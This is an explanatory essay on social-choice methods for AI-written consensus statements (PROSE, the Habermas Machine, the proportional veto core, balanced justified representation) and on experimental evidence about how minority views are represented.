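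A new sample rated these statements. The hundred participants whose opinions went into the slate never saw them, so unlike members of a Habermas Machine group, they had no chance to object through critiques. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a final check in which participants vote on the slate alongside their own statements. The slate would pass only if no participant's statement revealed a large enough group that the slate had neglected.

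### PROSE shares out words instead of statements

Fixing the number of statements requires guessing in advance how many viewpoints there are, and it leaves the total length uncontrolled. PROSE, the system from the 2025 sequel, instead works within a word limit and sets the number of statements and the length of each. It needs only some text from each person, such as a product review or website comments, not example ratings.

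If *B* is the word limit, each of the *n* people controls *B*/*n* words. In the tests on drug reviews, 80 people share 160 words, so each controls two. Two words are useless to one person, but people who like the same statement can combine theirs to cover its length.

In PROSE, the generative query GEN(*S*, ℓ, *x*) returns the statement of at most *x* words that the most people in *S* would rate at level ℓ or higher. Process 1 fixes the number of people, rather than the rating, and finds the highest rating they could all give.

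1. Begin with the highest approval level and the longest permitted length.
2. Generate several statements of at most that length for the people who are still waiting. Predict everyone's ratings, and take the statement that the most people approve at the current level.
3. Check whether its approvers control enough words to pay for it. If so, add it to the slate and remove just enough approvers to cover its length, starting with those who rate it highest. Then try the same length again.
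4. If they don't control enough, try the next shorter length. When no lengths are left, lower the approval level and return to the longest length that still fits.

The search ends when everybody has a statement. The exact test for entering the slate is:

$$|S_\alpha| \geq \left\lceil \frac{c(\alpha) \cdot n}{B} \right\rceil$$

where $S_\alpha$ is the set of waiting people who approve statement α at the current level, $c(\alpha)$ is its actual length in words, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

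For the drug reviews, a 30-word statement needs 30 × 80 / 160 = 15 approvers, and a 25-word statement needs 13, rounded up from 12.5. If 20 people approve the 30-word statement, it enters the slate, and PROSE removes the 15 with the highest predicted ratings. The other five stay in the search and can count toward another statement. A large group can therefore get one long statement or several shorter ones.

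In practice, PROSE starts at an approval level of 5.5 out of 6 and works down to 0 in nine steps. The longest statement it permits is 80 words and needs the support of 40 of the 80 reviewers, so PROSE adds one at the first step only if half the reviewers almost completely agree with it. Otherwise, it tries shorter statements, which need fewer supporters, before it accepts a lower level of approval.

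The smallest group that can get its own statement depends on the minimum statement length. Boehmer and colleagues set a minimum of ten words for the drug reviews, to keep the text meaningful. Ten words use up the shares of five people, about 6% of the reviewers, whereas a slate of five equal statements requires a group of 20%. For a set of comments about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, 41 people share 164 words and the minimum is eight words, so two people are enough. However, a small group gets only a short statement, which leaves little room for reasons.

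### Penalising vague statements

When Boehmer and colleagues used language models to predict ratings, the models tended to favour short, generic statements. If PROSE had relied on those predictions, it could have filled a slate with remarks that nobody disputes. It therefore asks GPT-4o for two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how far the person would agree with the statement's details, and specificity measures how many details of the person's own opinion appear in it. The predicted rating is:

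$$\text{agreement} - \frac{6 - \text{specificity}}{5}$$

Suppose a person fully agrees with a bland statement that contains none of their details. The statement scores 6 for agreement and 1 for specificity, and subtracting the penalty for low specificity gives 6 − 1 = 5. A more detailed statement that scores 5.5 for agreement and 4 for specificity gets 5.5 − 0.4 = 5.1, so it wins. The penalty is never more than one point at this setting, but users of PROSE can increase it if they want more detail.

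The specificity score has a small weight, but it brings PROSE a little closer to measuring fidelity because it depends on whether the person's points appear in the text. The lowest rating is 0, so at the final approval level every statement counts as approved by everyone. PROSE also drops the minimum length at that level. The last people in the search are therefore sure to get a statement, but it may be very short, and they may not agree with it.

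### Grouping people by stance rather than wording

Like the earlier system, PROSE finds similar people and then asks GPT-4o to write a statement for them. It represents each participant in two ways: a ready-made text embedding from OpenAI, and a set of scores on 50 points drawn from the group's opinions.

Ready-made embeddings can rate two statements as similar because they share wording, even when they express opposite opinions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives the example of a participant who wanted something to be legal and religion to have no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but one embedding gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.82 for a statement of the same opinion in different words.

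They built 875 tests of this kind and ran four embedding models on them. The models picked the statement with the matching opinion between 6% and 48% of the time. On real participants' preferences, the same models were right 58% to 65% of the time, probably because people who agree often use similar words. OpenAI's embedding was not one of the four. PROSE's second map should have less of this problem because it directly checks whether each point fits the person's opinion.

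Every statement has to pass the entry test, so a badly chosen group usually doesn't put a bad one on the slate. The greater danger is that a minority's statement never gets written because the embedding scattered its members among other groups. PROSE reduces this risk by using several methods to choose groups at each step. One picks a random person and their nearest neighbours. Another adjusts the odds so that everybody has a similar chance of being in the chosen group, which should help people with unusual opinions. A third builds tight clusters and favours the tightest, and a fourth collects everyone who approves of an earlier draft. In the first three, the group is just large enough to be entitled to a statement of the current length.

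GPT-4o then writes a statement for the chosen group. It is instructed to give a short, strong opinion in one person's voice, with a single clear stance and a very high level of detail. Unlike the earlier prompt, this one has no mention of the least satisfied member and no instruction to leave out disagreements, so a dissenter in the group depends more on the ratings for protection.

PROSE also takes some shortcuts that its proofs don't allow for. For the drug reviews, even the guarantee for perfect predictions requires the search to try every even length from 2 to 160 words, but PROSE tries only 17 of those 80 lengths to save money. Boehmer and colleagues justify this by noting that a cheaper search did well in their simulations. The loss may be small, since a limit of 16 words also allows a statement of 14, but the search could in theory miss a statement that deserves a place on the slate.

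### The cost of generating every candidate

Even with these shortcuts, PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes to write each slate in the tests, and GPT-4o read 9.6 to 25.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is acceptable for a public consultation that lasts weeks, but not for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds.

In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) want a chatbot to consult simulated members of the public before it answers a contentious question. They find that the generative query used by both slate systems takes too many model calls for this. Their alternative drops the query. It keeps a pool of perhaps a thousand simulated people and selects about ten whose answers should represent the rest.

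The selection resembles PROSE's search. Each person starts with an equal budget, and the program gradually lowers the approval level until some answer's supporters have enough combined budget to select it. But every answer comes from one simulated person, so no model has to write a compromise for a cluster. Kraiczy and colleagues leave it to later work to determine how the chatbot should combine the ten answers into a single reply.

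## What can be proved about minorities under each aim

Suppose ten people must choose a statement about their shared courtyard. Statement P asks for plants everywhere, O asks for parking everywhere, and C is a compromise with some of each. Six of the people are gardeners, who rate P at 6 out of 6, C at 4 and O at 0. The other four are drivers, who rate O at 6, C at 4 and P at 0.

The Habermas Machine and generative social choice both end with a rule that selects statements. Mathematicians can prove facts about such rules that hold for every group and topic, so the four drivers can learn from a proof what they are sure to get, even if the six gardeners would rather ignore them.

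### A slight majority is enough under the Schulze rule

P beats both C and O by 6 votes to 4, so the Schulze rule elects P. C loses even though all ten people rate it fairly well. Any majority would be enough, even 51 people out of 100. Because the rule uses only rankings, P would still win if the gardeners rated C at 5.9.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes a broader version of this property, the majority criterion for solid coalitions. If a majority prefers every statement in some set to every statement outside it, the winner must come from that set. Suppose a model writes five versions of P, and the gardeners prefer all five to C and O. One of the five must then win, and the drivers can at most influence which one.

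Replacing the Schulze rule with a similar rule would not help the drivers. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), the only other well-established rule with similar properties is Ranked Pairs. Ranked Pairs also elects any option that beats every rival head to head, so it picks P too.

Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced their group statements. Chooi and colleagues reply that this result is an average across many groups, and that a system meant to find common ground should guarantee minorities some influence in every group.

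### A veto in proportion to numbers

In March 2026, Chooi and colleagues proposed the proportional veto core as the standard for a single statement. The economist Hervé Moulin had introduced it in 1981 for elections with a fixed list of candidates. The idea, as *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) explains it, is that any fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the candidates.

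To apply this to text, give every possible statement a weight, so that all the weights add up to 1. A coalition of people *T* blocks a statement if there is a set of statements *S* that every member of *T* prefers to it, and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the total weight of the statements in *S*, $|T|$ is the number of people in the coalition, and *n* is the number of people in the whole group. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition blocks.

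The inequality follows from a proportional veto, which lets a coalition with 40% of the people veto 40% of the weight. Suppose all its members prefer the same statements, which together have more than 60% of the weight, to statement A. Then A and the remaining statements together have less than 40% of the weight, so the coalition can veto all of them.

With equal weights, P, C and O each have weight 1/3. The four drivers prefer both C and O to P. Those two statements have a combined weight of 2/3, which is more than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the drivers block P. The six gardeners prefer both P and C to O and need a combined weight above only 0.4, so they block O. Only C remains unblocked, because each group prefers just one statement to it, and 1/3 is below both thresholds.

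Now suppose one driver becomes a gardener, so that the split is 7 to 3. The three remaining drivers need more than 0.7 to block P, but the statements they prefer to P weigh only 2/3. The seven gardeners need more than 0.3 to block C, and they can do so because they prefer P, which weighs 1/3. The veto core then contains only P, so it doesn't always include a compromise. With three equally weighted statements, it protects a minority like the drivers only if they make up more than a third of the group.

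Smaller minorities gain some protection when there are more statements. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) note in *Computing the proportional veto core* that, with *n* voters and *m* candidates, the core never includes a candidate that more than *n*/*m* voters rank last. With ten people and three statements, the limit is 3.33, so it takes four people to rule out a statement they all rank last. With twenty statements, each person can rule one out alone. This protection is modest because it covers only the statement each person ranks last.

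Moulin proved that at least one candidate always survives when the list is finite, and there is a simple procedure for finding one. Suppose ten people have a list of eleven statements. Each person in turn strikes out the statement they like least among those left, and the one that remains wins. Now suppose four people want to block the winner. Each of them struck out a statement they liked less than the winner, so the set of statements that all four prefer to the winner can't include those four statements or the winner itself. That leaves at most six of the eleven, or 55% of the weight, and the four need more than 60% to block. The same argument works for a coalition of any size.

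### Critical epsilon

The number of possible statements has no limit, and then the core can be empty. If there is always another statement that everybody likes slightly better, the whole group together can block anything. Chooi and colleagues therefore make blocking harder by adding a margin, ε, to the weight a coalition needs:

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

The critical epsilon of a statement is the smallest margin at which nobody can block it. In the 6 to 4 case, C scores zero, P scores 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.07, and O scores about 0.27. P scores nearly as well as C, although four of the ten people rate it at 0. Critical epsilon, like the Schulze rule, uses rankings, so it can't show how much those four dislike P.

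Chooi and colleagues also ask whether the Habermas Machine's sixteen drafts are enough. By their formula, sixteen random drafts have a 95% chance of including at least one with a critical epsilon of about 0.19 or less, and thirty drafts lower that threshold to 0.1. Identifying that draft is much harder. Their procedure draws a set of statements, then repeatedly has a randomly chosen person strike out the worst one. By the formula, it needs roughly 10,800 statements for a 95% chance of ending with one whose critical epsilon is 0.1 or less.

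A coalition's power depends on weights that the procedure can only estimate from samples. Suppose half the group prefers one statement and half prefers another. The statement with slightly more weight is in the core, and identifying it is like testing whether a coin is slightly biased. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem, and halving the margin takes about four times as many samples.

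The required number doesn't grow with the population, so the procedure would work as well for a country as for a town. The number is also a worst case, and in the simulations, samples of twenty statements and twenty voters nearly always led to a score of zero.

### The choice of weights can change the winner

In the 6 to 4 example, P survives if it has at least 0.4 of the weight, and O survives if it has at least 0.6. C survives if P has no more than 0.4 and O has no more than 0.6. Different ways of setting the weights therefore produce different winners from the same ten people.

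| Source of the weights | P | C | O | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | C |
| Share of first choices | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | P |
| Average rating, with each person's ratings scaled to add up to 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 | C |
| Output of a model that mostly writes in favour of parking | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | O |

In the last row, six out of ten people rate the only remaining statement at 0 but can't block it. The minority wins because of the model's tendencies, though it would lose any ordinary vote.

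Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights have to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using the output of a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, because such models seem more politically moderate. They also suggest asking a model to write from the perspective of randomly chosen participants. However, if each of the ten people's statements simply expressed their first choice, the second method would produce the second row of the table and P would win.

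Equal weights are not obviously neutral either, because they depend on which statements are on the list. Chooi and colleagues imagine a continuous range of options from 0 to 1. Ninety-nine people like only option 0, and one person likes only option 1. Spreading the weight evenly over the range gives both options a weight of zero, so the voters could veto the only two options that anybody wants.

*Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) extended Moulin's definition to unequal weights for both voters and candidates. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) treats the weighting as an adjustable setting. It ranges from a core based on first choices, which favours the majority, to Moulin's core, which protects minorities more. The second and first rows of the table show these two ends, respectively, for the ten people.

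The weights also explain why the veto core and the Schulze rule disagree over clones. Copies of a statement add weight in the veto core but not under the Schulze rule. If a list contains P three times and C and O once each, the copies of P have a combined weight of 0.6, and the veto core's outcome changes from C to P.

The Habermas Machine's designers chose their rule to prevent such effects, but Chooi and colleagues accept them. In their example of 99 neutral drafts and one insult, the neutral drafts together have a weight of 0.99, so any group that makes up more than 1% of the population and ranks the insult last can block it.

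That protection depends on the model usually writing something the minority prefers. If nine in ten drafts are versions of P, the four drivers can't block them all. Both approaches need a model that writes a fair range of drafts.

### A lottery as another kind of guarantee

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* offers a guarantee for single statements that takes into account how strong people's preferences are. Its method selects a statement by lottery, with the odds chosen to maximize Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. The resulting lottery is in the "ex-ante core", which means that no group could make its members better off by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to other statements.

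For the 6 to 4 split, this lottery always picks C. The six gardeners could claim a 60% chance of P, but that would be worth only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to each of them, and C is worth 4. With seven gardeners, the claim is a 70% chance of P, worth 4.2 to each. The lottery then gives P a 10% chance and C a 90% chance, which is also worth 4.2 to each gardener. One person changing sides therefore shifts the odds slightly, whereas the veto core with equal weights switches from C to P. However, the lottery depends on ratings, which have the problems that led Tessler and colleagues to use rankings.

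### Balanced justified representation

A slate can include P and O together, so a minority doesn't need to block the majority's statement if it can claim one of its own. Balanced justified representation (BJR) specifies when a group has such a claim. Fish and colleagues define it for a slate of *k* statements and *n* people. The slate passes if there is some way to match each person to one statement on it, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), that leaves no coalition with a valid complaint. A coalition *S* has a valid complaint if there are a statement α and a rating level θ such that:

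1. $|S| \geq n/k$, so the coalition is large enough to deserve a statement.
2. $u_i(\alpha) \geq \theta$ for every person *i* in *S*, so all its members rate α at the level θ or higher.
3. $u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta$ for every person *i* in *S*, where $\omega(i)$ is the statement matched to that person. All of them rate their own match below that level.

The statement α can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written yet, so the guarantee is much stronger than a guarantee of choosing well from a given list.

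For the ten people and a slate of two, a coalition needs five members. Process 1, which repeatedly finds the best statement for *n*/*k* of the people not yet matched to one, picks P first because at least five people rate it at 6. It matches P to five gardeners. One gardener and four drivers remain, and C is the only statement that none of them rates at 0, so the final slate is P and C.

P with O also satisfies BJR. The sixth gardener has to be matched to O and rates it at 0, but a valid complaint needs five people. Choosing P twice also passes, even though all four drivers are matched to a statement they rate at 0, because they are one person short. BJR is therefore a minimum standard that some quite poor slates can meet, and Process 1 does better than it requires in this example. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds a separate diversity requirement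 because BJR doesn't explicitly account for diversity.

### Why Process 1 always satisfies it

The proof considers any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all rate some statement α at θ or higher. Process 1 eventually gives everyone a statement, so there is a first round in which a member of this group gets one.

At the start of that round, the whole group is still waiting, so the generative query could have returned α, which at least *n*/*k* waiting people rate at θ or higher. The query returns the best available statement by this measure, so at least *n*/*k* waiting people must also rate the returned statement at θ or higher. Process 1 assigns that statement to the people who rate it highest, so the group member who receives it must rate it at θ or higher too, and the complaint fails.

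The argument shows that at least one member of every such group is satisfied, but not that the others are. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger rule in which a group could complain whenever all its members preferred some other statement to their match. They found that sometimes no slate can meet this rule.

Their example has two separate groups of three people and a slate of three statements, so any two people can complain. One of the groups must receive no more than one statement that its members care about. Its members rate three statements in a circle:

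| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the slate includes only α for this group, persons 2 and 3 would both prefer β. If it includes only β, persons 1 and 3 would prefer γ, and if it includes only γ, persons 1 and 2 would prefer α. BJR avoids this problem by counting a coalition's objection only if the new statement reaches a single rating level for every member and none of their current matches reach it. For persons 2 and 3 to object to α, that level would have to be above 1, because person 2 rates α at 1. Person 3 rates β no higher than 1, so no such level exists.

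### One specific statement or two shared ones

An older axiom called justified representation lets any number of people share a statement. Suppose two of three people hold one view, the third holds another, and the slate has three statements. A slate with one statement for the pair and two for the third person would satisfy the axiom because everyone has something they like, even though two-thirds of the people would have only one-third of the slate.

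There are two ways to rule this out. Extended justified representation adds up each person's ratings for every statement on the slate, so a large group can demand several statements. BJR instead limits how many people can share each one. Fish and colleagues use a table with two people and two places on the slate to show how the results differ:

| | Person 1's own statement | Person 2's own statement | First shared statement | Second shared statement |
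|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under extended justified representation, a slate of the two personal statements is worth 3 + 0 = 3 to each person, and a slate of the two shared statements is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so the personal statements fail the axiom. Only the personal statements satisfy BJR, because with two people and two places, each person counts as a large enough group and can complain if their match scores less than 3.

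Fish and colleagues prefer this result because they want to avoid vague slates. A city council looking for policies with wide support might reasonably prefer the shared ones.

BJR also allows a large group to get less than its share. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people and four statements, in which three people share a view and the other three each hold a different one. The slate has one statement that suits only two of the three who agree, plus one for each of the other people. The third member of the group is matched to someone else's statement but can't object alone, because a coalition needs at least 1.5 people. Half the population therefore gets a quarter of the slate, even though two other statements would have suited all three members of the group.

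In their work on simulated participants, Kraiczy and colleagues use an axiom that entitles larger groups to several places. If a group is large enough for two places and all its members rate some unselected answer at a given level, the slate must include at least two answers that someone in the group rates that highly. In the two-person table, this axiom also accepts the personal statements and rejects the shared ones, so giving large groups more places doesn't have to make the text vaguer.

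### When the model can't read everyone's opinion

The proof for Process 1 assumes that the model can process together the opinions of everyone not yet assigned a statement. Fish and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail if the model can process only a few people's opinions at a time.

Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 100 people, so each statement should serve 20, and the model can read at most 16 people's opinions per query. Everyone approves of one popular statement, but for every set of up to 16 people there is also a niche statement that only they approve of. The niche statement suits the people in a query as well as the popular one does, so every query might return a niche statement, however many queries are made. Five niche statements satisfy at most 80 people, which leaves at least 20 with no statement on the slate that they approve of, even though they all approve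 of the popular one.

Reading twenty people's opinions at a time is enough in principle, because a program could try every possible group of twenty, but there are far too many groups. Even much larger queries don't always solve the problem. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers an eighth of the population, no procedure can guarantee BJR with fewer than this many generative queries:

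$$\frac{2}{k}\, e^{n/(12k)}$$

For a slate of ten, this comes to about 830 queries with 1,000 people and about 3 × 10³⁵ with 10,000. In the proof, the popular statements are hidden because people are divided at random into camps that no single query can detect. With 1,000 people, there are five camps of about 200, each with a statement that all its members approve of. A query covers 125 people, usually about 25 from each camp. The model therefore ranks niche statements that please any fifty people above the camps' own statements.

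These examples require a niche statement for every possible combination of people, which is unrealistic because real opinions have more structure. On a left-to-right scale, for example, a statement that appeals to people at both ends will usually appeal to those in the middle too.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how freely statements can divide people into those who rate them highly and those who don't. It is the largest number of people for whom every possible subset has a statement that all its members rate at or above some level and all the others rate below it. If people and statements are points on a line, and people prefer statements closer to them, the VC dimension is 2. Statements can separate any two people in every possible way, but with three people, any statement that pleases the outer two also pleases the one in the middle. In three dimensions, such as social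 views, economic views and religion, the VC dimension is 4.

If the VC dimension is some finite number *d*, Process 2 can use random samples of the population. It satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of failure, and the number of people in each query is at most a constant times

$$k^4\left(d + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population, so in theory the method could serve a whole country. But it depends heavily on the number of statements, $k$, because the sample has to estimate each statement's support to within about $1/(4k^2)$ of the population. For five statements, that is one percentage point. With *d* = 4 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula then gives about 5,400 people multiplied by an unspecified constant. The abortion study had only a hundred participants, so it used Process 1. The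 theorem also doesn't show that a model with a limited context window can read enough opinions to get the guarantee.

### When the model's answers are slightly wrong

Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the procedure behind PROSE, one that allows for mistakes. They allow predicted ratings to be wrong by up to β points, and describe errors in the generative query with three more parameters:

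- γ is the share of the possible supporters that the query finds. At γ = 0.8, if the best statement has 20 supporters, the one it returns has at least 16.
- δ is how far those supporters' ratings can fall below the requested level. (It has nothing to do with the risk of failure in Process 2.)
- μ covers errors about length. At μ = 0.75, a query that allows 40 words only has to do as well as the best statement of up to 30 words. Boehmer and colleagues included this because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

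With perfect answers, a coalition has a valid complaint if it controls enough words for a statement that all its members rate at least θ, and they all rate their matched statements below θ. When the answers contain errors, the theorem rules out complaints only from coalitions that are at least $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times the size needed with perfect answers, and whose members all rate their matched statements below θ − (2β + δ).

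Suppose β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.75. In the drug-review tests, a 30-word statement needed 15 people. With these values, the theorem would protect only groups of 25 or more, and only if they rated their matched statements more than three points below one they could have had. For example, if they could all have had a statement they rated at 5, the theorem would rule out slates where all of them rated their matches below 2.

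The prediction error counts twice because it can do harm at two points. PROSE may underestimate a good statement and not add it until it has lowered its threshold. By then, it may also have overestimated a worse statement and assigned it to a member of the group.

No other algorithm could improve on the 2β + δ in the worst case. The increase in group size is also close to the best possible. When γ is 0.8 and there are no length errors, the theorem requires groups to be 1.25 times as large. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below about 1.18 for a slate of twenty statements.

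The theorem also requires the search to repeat each query at every higher approval level, so it doesn't cover PROSE's lower-compute search. It needs a limit on the prediction error for every person and statement too, which GPT-4o's average error in the abortion tests doesn't provide. If even one prediction could be wrong by three points on a scale from 0 to 6, 2β would be 6 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying any particular slate.

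### Slate size decides which minorities have a claim

For the six gardeners and four drivers, BJR requires more as the slate grows, even though nobody's opinion changes:

| Statements on the slate | People needed for a claim | What BJR requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Nothing: P, C or O would pass |
| 2 | 5 | At least one P |
| 3 | 4 | At least one P and one O |
| 4 | 3 | At least two P and one O |
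| 5 | 2 | Exactly three P and two O |

The first row shows why Chooi and colleagues needed a different idea for single statements. With only one statement, a coalition has to include everyone, so one satisfied person is enough to defeat any complaint. Process 1 would still choose C, because it picks the statement whose lowest rating is highest, but BJR doesn't require that choice.

With three statements on the slate, the four drivers are a large enough group to claim one. With five, Process 1 produces three copies of P and two of O, if the slate can repeat a statement, which matches the 6 to 4 split exactly. C, which served a mixed group on the slate of two, is no longer included because nobody has to share a statement with someone from the other side.

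In PROSE, the length of statements indicates how common an opinion is. Boehmer and colleagues give an example with nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. If each opinion gets a statement that uses a tenth of the word limit, everyone has a statement they like, but a reader would think the opinions were equally common. Their version of BJR requires statements of the majority's opinion to take up nine-tenths of the words. The dissenter still has a claim to the remaining tenth, if that is enough words to express the view.

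Whoever sets the slate size or the word limit therefore also decides how small a minority can be and still have a claim. Two of the thirty households in the earlier courtyard example wanted a chicken coop, and they would have no claim under BJR unless the slate had at least fifteen statements.

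## Experiments with the Habermas Machine: what happened to minority views

The Habermas Machine comes with no formal guarantee for minorities, so experiments are needed to show how they fare under it. Tessler and colleagues ran seven experiments with adults in the United Kingdom in 2023, and registered the sample sizes and main analyses in advance.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
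| Human mediators | 439 people, 75 groups | The machine's statement against a human mediator's |
| Main cohorts 1 to 3 | 1,692 people, 349 groups | The first winning statement against the revised one |
| Critique exclusion | 245 people, 50 groups | New statements written with and without the critiques |
| Opinion exposure | 372 people, 75 groups | Reading the other members' opinions instead of group statements |
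| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 people in small groups | Views before and after discussion |

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training in how to write a group statement and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay for statements their group preferred. In each round, the other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critique stage.

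Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. Length could partly explain these results, because it affected people's ratings and the machine's statements averaged 126 words to the mediators' 105. But the difference in agreement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

The margin is modest, and a professional mediator might eliminate it. The experiment also shows little about minorities, because the 56% figure combines everyone's choices and outside raters found no reliable difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

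### What the critiques changed

The three main cohorts completed the whole procedure, including critiques, in 1,047 rounds. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial winning statement 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third.

The critique-exclusion experiment tested whether people preferred revised statements only because they saw them last and had put effort into improving them. Everybody wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't, even after an adjustment for length. The content of the critiques therefore improved the statements, at least in the eyes of the group as a whole.

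The 66% preference for the revised statement was measured across whole groups, so it doesn't show whether minorities preferred it. Dissenters can use the critique stage, but so can majority members who want a firmer text. Suppose the minority made up 29% of every group, its average size in divided groups. The 66% could then include every dissenter and 52% of the majority, or no dissenters and 93% of the majority.

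### How to estimate minority weight

To look for the minority in the text itself, Tessler and colleagues estimated the minority weight with an embedding model called Sentence-T5.

1. For each question, they wrote one text that affirms the position and one that rejects it, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite. They embedded both, along with every opinion and group statement.
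2. They drew a line from the rejecting text to the affirming one and projected every passage onto it, which gave each passage a single number for its position.
3. They identified the minority from members' own ratings before the discussion.
4. They took all the groups with the same split, such as four against one, and used a regression to find the weights on members' opinions that best reproduced the positions of the group statements. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to 1.
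5. They added up the weights on the minority's opinions, then averaged the totals over the different splits.

If the minority's opinions are at 0 on the line and the majority's are at 10, a statement at 7.1 has a minority weight of 0.29, and a statement at 6.4 has a weight of 0.36. The researchers found an average minority weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched minorities' 29% share of members, and 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03.

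In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe this as fair representation at first, followed by a tendency to over-weight the minority. They think this happens because the first statement appeals to the majority, dissenters object to it, and the revision moves towards their views. The critique-exclusion experiment fits this account because it shows that critiques make a difference, but its main results are rankings and ratings rather than minority weight. A direct test would compare the minority weight of statements written with and without the critiques.

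The shift is also small. In the example, the statement moves from 7.1 to 6.4, which is still well on the majority's side.

### What the weight leaves out

Chooi and colleagues object that the 0.36 is an average. A fair share differs from group to group, since one dissenter among five people is 20% of the group and two are 40%. An average slightly above the minority's share could come from a machine that gives every dissenter slightly more than their share, or from one that gives some dissenters far more and ignores others.

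For 96% of group statements, the position fell within the range of the members' own opinions, but this doesn't show that the statements included minority views. In a divided group, that range stretches from one side to the other, so a statement that simply repeated the majority's view would also fall within it.

The weight measures only stance, so a statement that takes no side might fall near 5 in the example and get a minority weight of 0.5, even if it mentions none of the dissenters' concerns. Those concerns would appear mainly in the rest of the embedding, which the researchers leave out of this calculation.

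The positions are also only a rough measure of what people think. Their correlation with the ratings people gave before the discussion was 0.64, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. If the positions were pure noise, the regression would tend to weight every member's opinion equally, which would give the minority exactly its share of the group. The 0.29 is therefore weaker evidence of fair drafting than it looks. Noise is a less likely explanation for the 0.36, because it would tend to pull the estimate back towards 0.29.

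A minority view may be absent from a small group. If one person in ten holds a view, about 59% of randomly formed groups of five will include nobody who holds it. The analysis also divides each group into only two sides, so someone who supports the majority's position for an unusual reason counts as part of the majority.

### How opinions moved

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured how united a group was by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side. A group of five scores 100 points if everyone is on the same side, 60 if it splits four to one, and 20 if it splits three to two.

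This score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, or about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five crosses from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40. An average rise of eight points would therefore result if one person crossed over in every fifth discussion and nobody else moved. Even so, the share of groups with no split between sides rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort.

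Some disagreement was present at the start of 803 of 1,047 rounds (about 77%). The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues take the minority's growth as a sign that the statements did not simply favor the majority.

However, a majority has more members to lose, so if everybody were equally likely to switch sides, minorities would grow more often than majorities. The opposite happened. Given that 29% of members were in the minority, each dissenter seems to have been roughly three times as likely to switch sides as each member of the majority. This estimate is crude because it assumes that one person switched directly from one side to the other each time, and some people may have started or ended at neutral.

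In the survey after each round, participants said their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%. Yet when asked what best expressed their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion in 66.6% of rounds. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people chose the group's text without reporting that it had changed their mind, and their choice in those rounds is not evidence of persuasion. Perhaps the machine had put their view better than they could in five minutes.

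### Persuasion, accommodation or pressure

A dissenter may move towards the group because the statement contains a good argument, because they want the group to be able to agree on something, or because they feel outnumbered. The change in their rating looks the same in all three cases.

In the opinion-exposure experiment, participants rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement within groups did not change. The difference from the main cohorts was statistically reliable. These participants had read the other members' arguments and could work out who was on which side, so neither reading the arguments nor knowing that one is outnumbered seems to be enough to produce the shift.

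This experiment also left out the critique stage, so the missing group statement was not the only difference. But people don't seem to need critiques to converge. The human mediator experiment had none, and an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the mediator's statement beat the machine's.

People, then, seem to move in response to a text written on behalf of the group. Such a text may still put pressure on dissenters by showing them what everyone else has settled on. Tessler and colleagues tested one form of this pressure. For each group, they calculated the share of group statements on the majority's side of the median opinion, then checked whether members who saw more of these statements moved further towards the majority. They found no relationship, and concluded that people moved because of what the statements contained, not simply because they were exposed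 to the majority's view.

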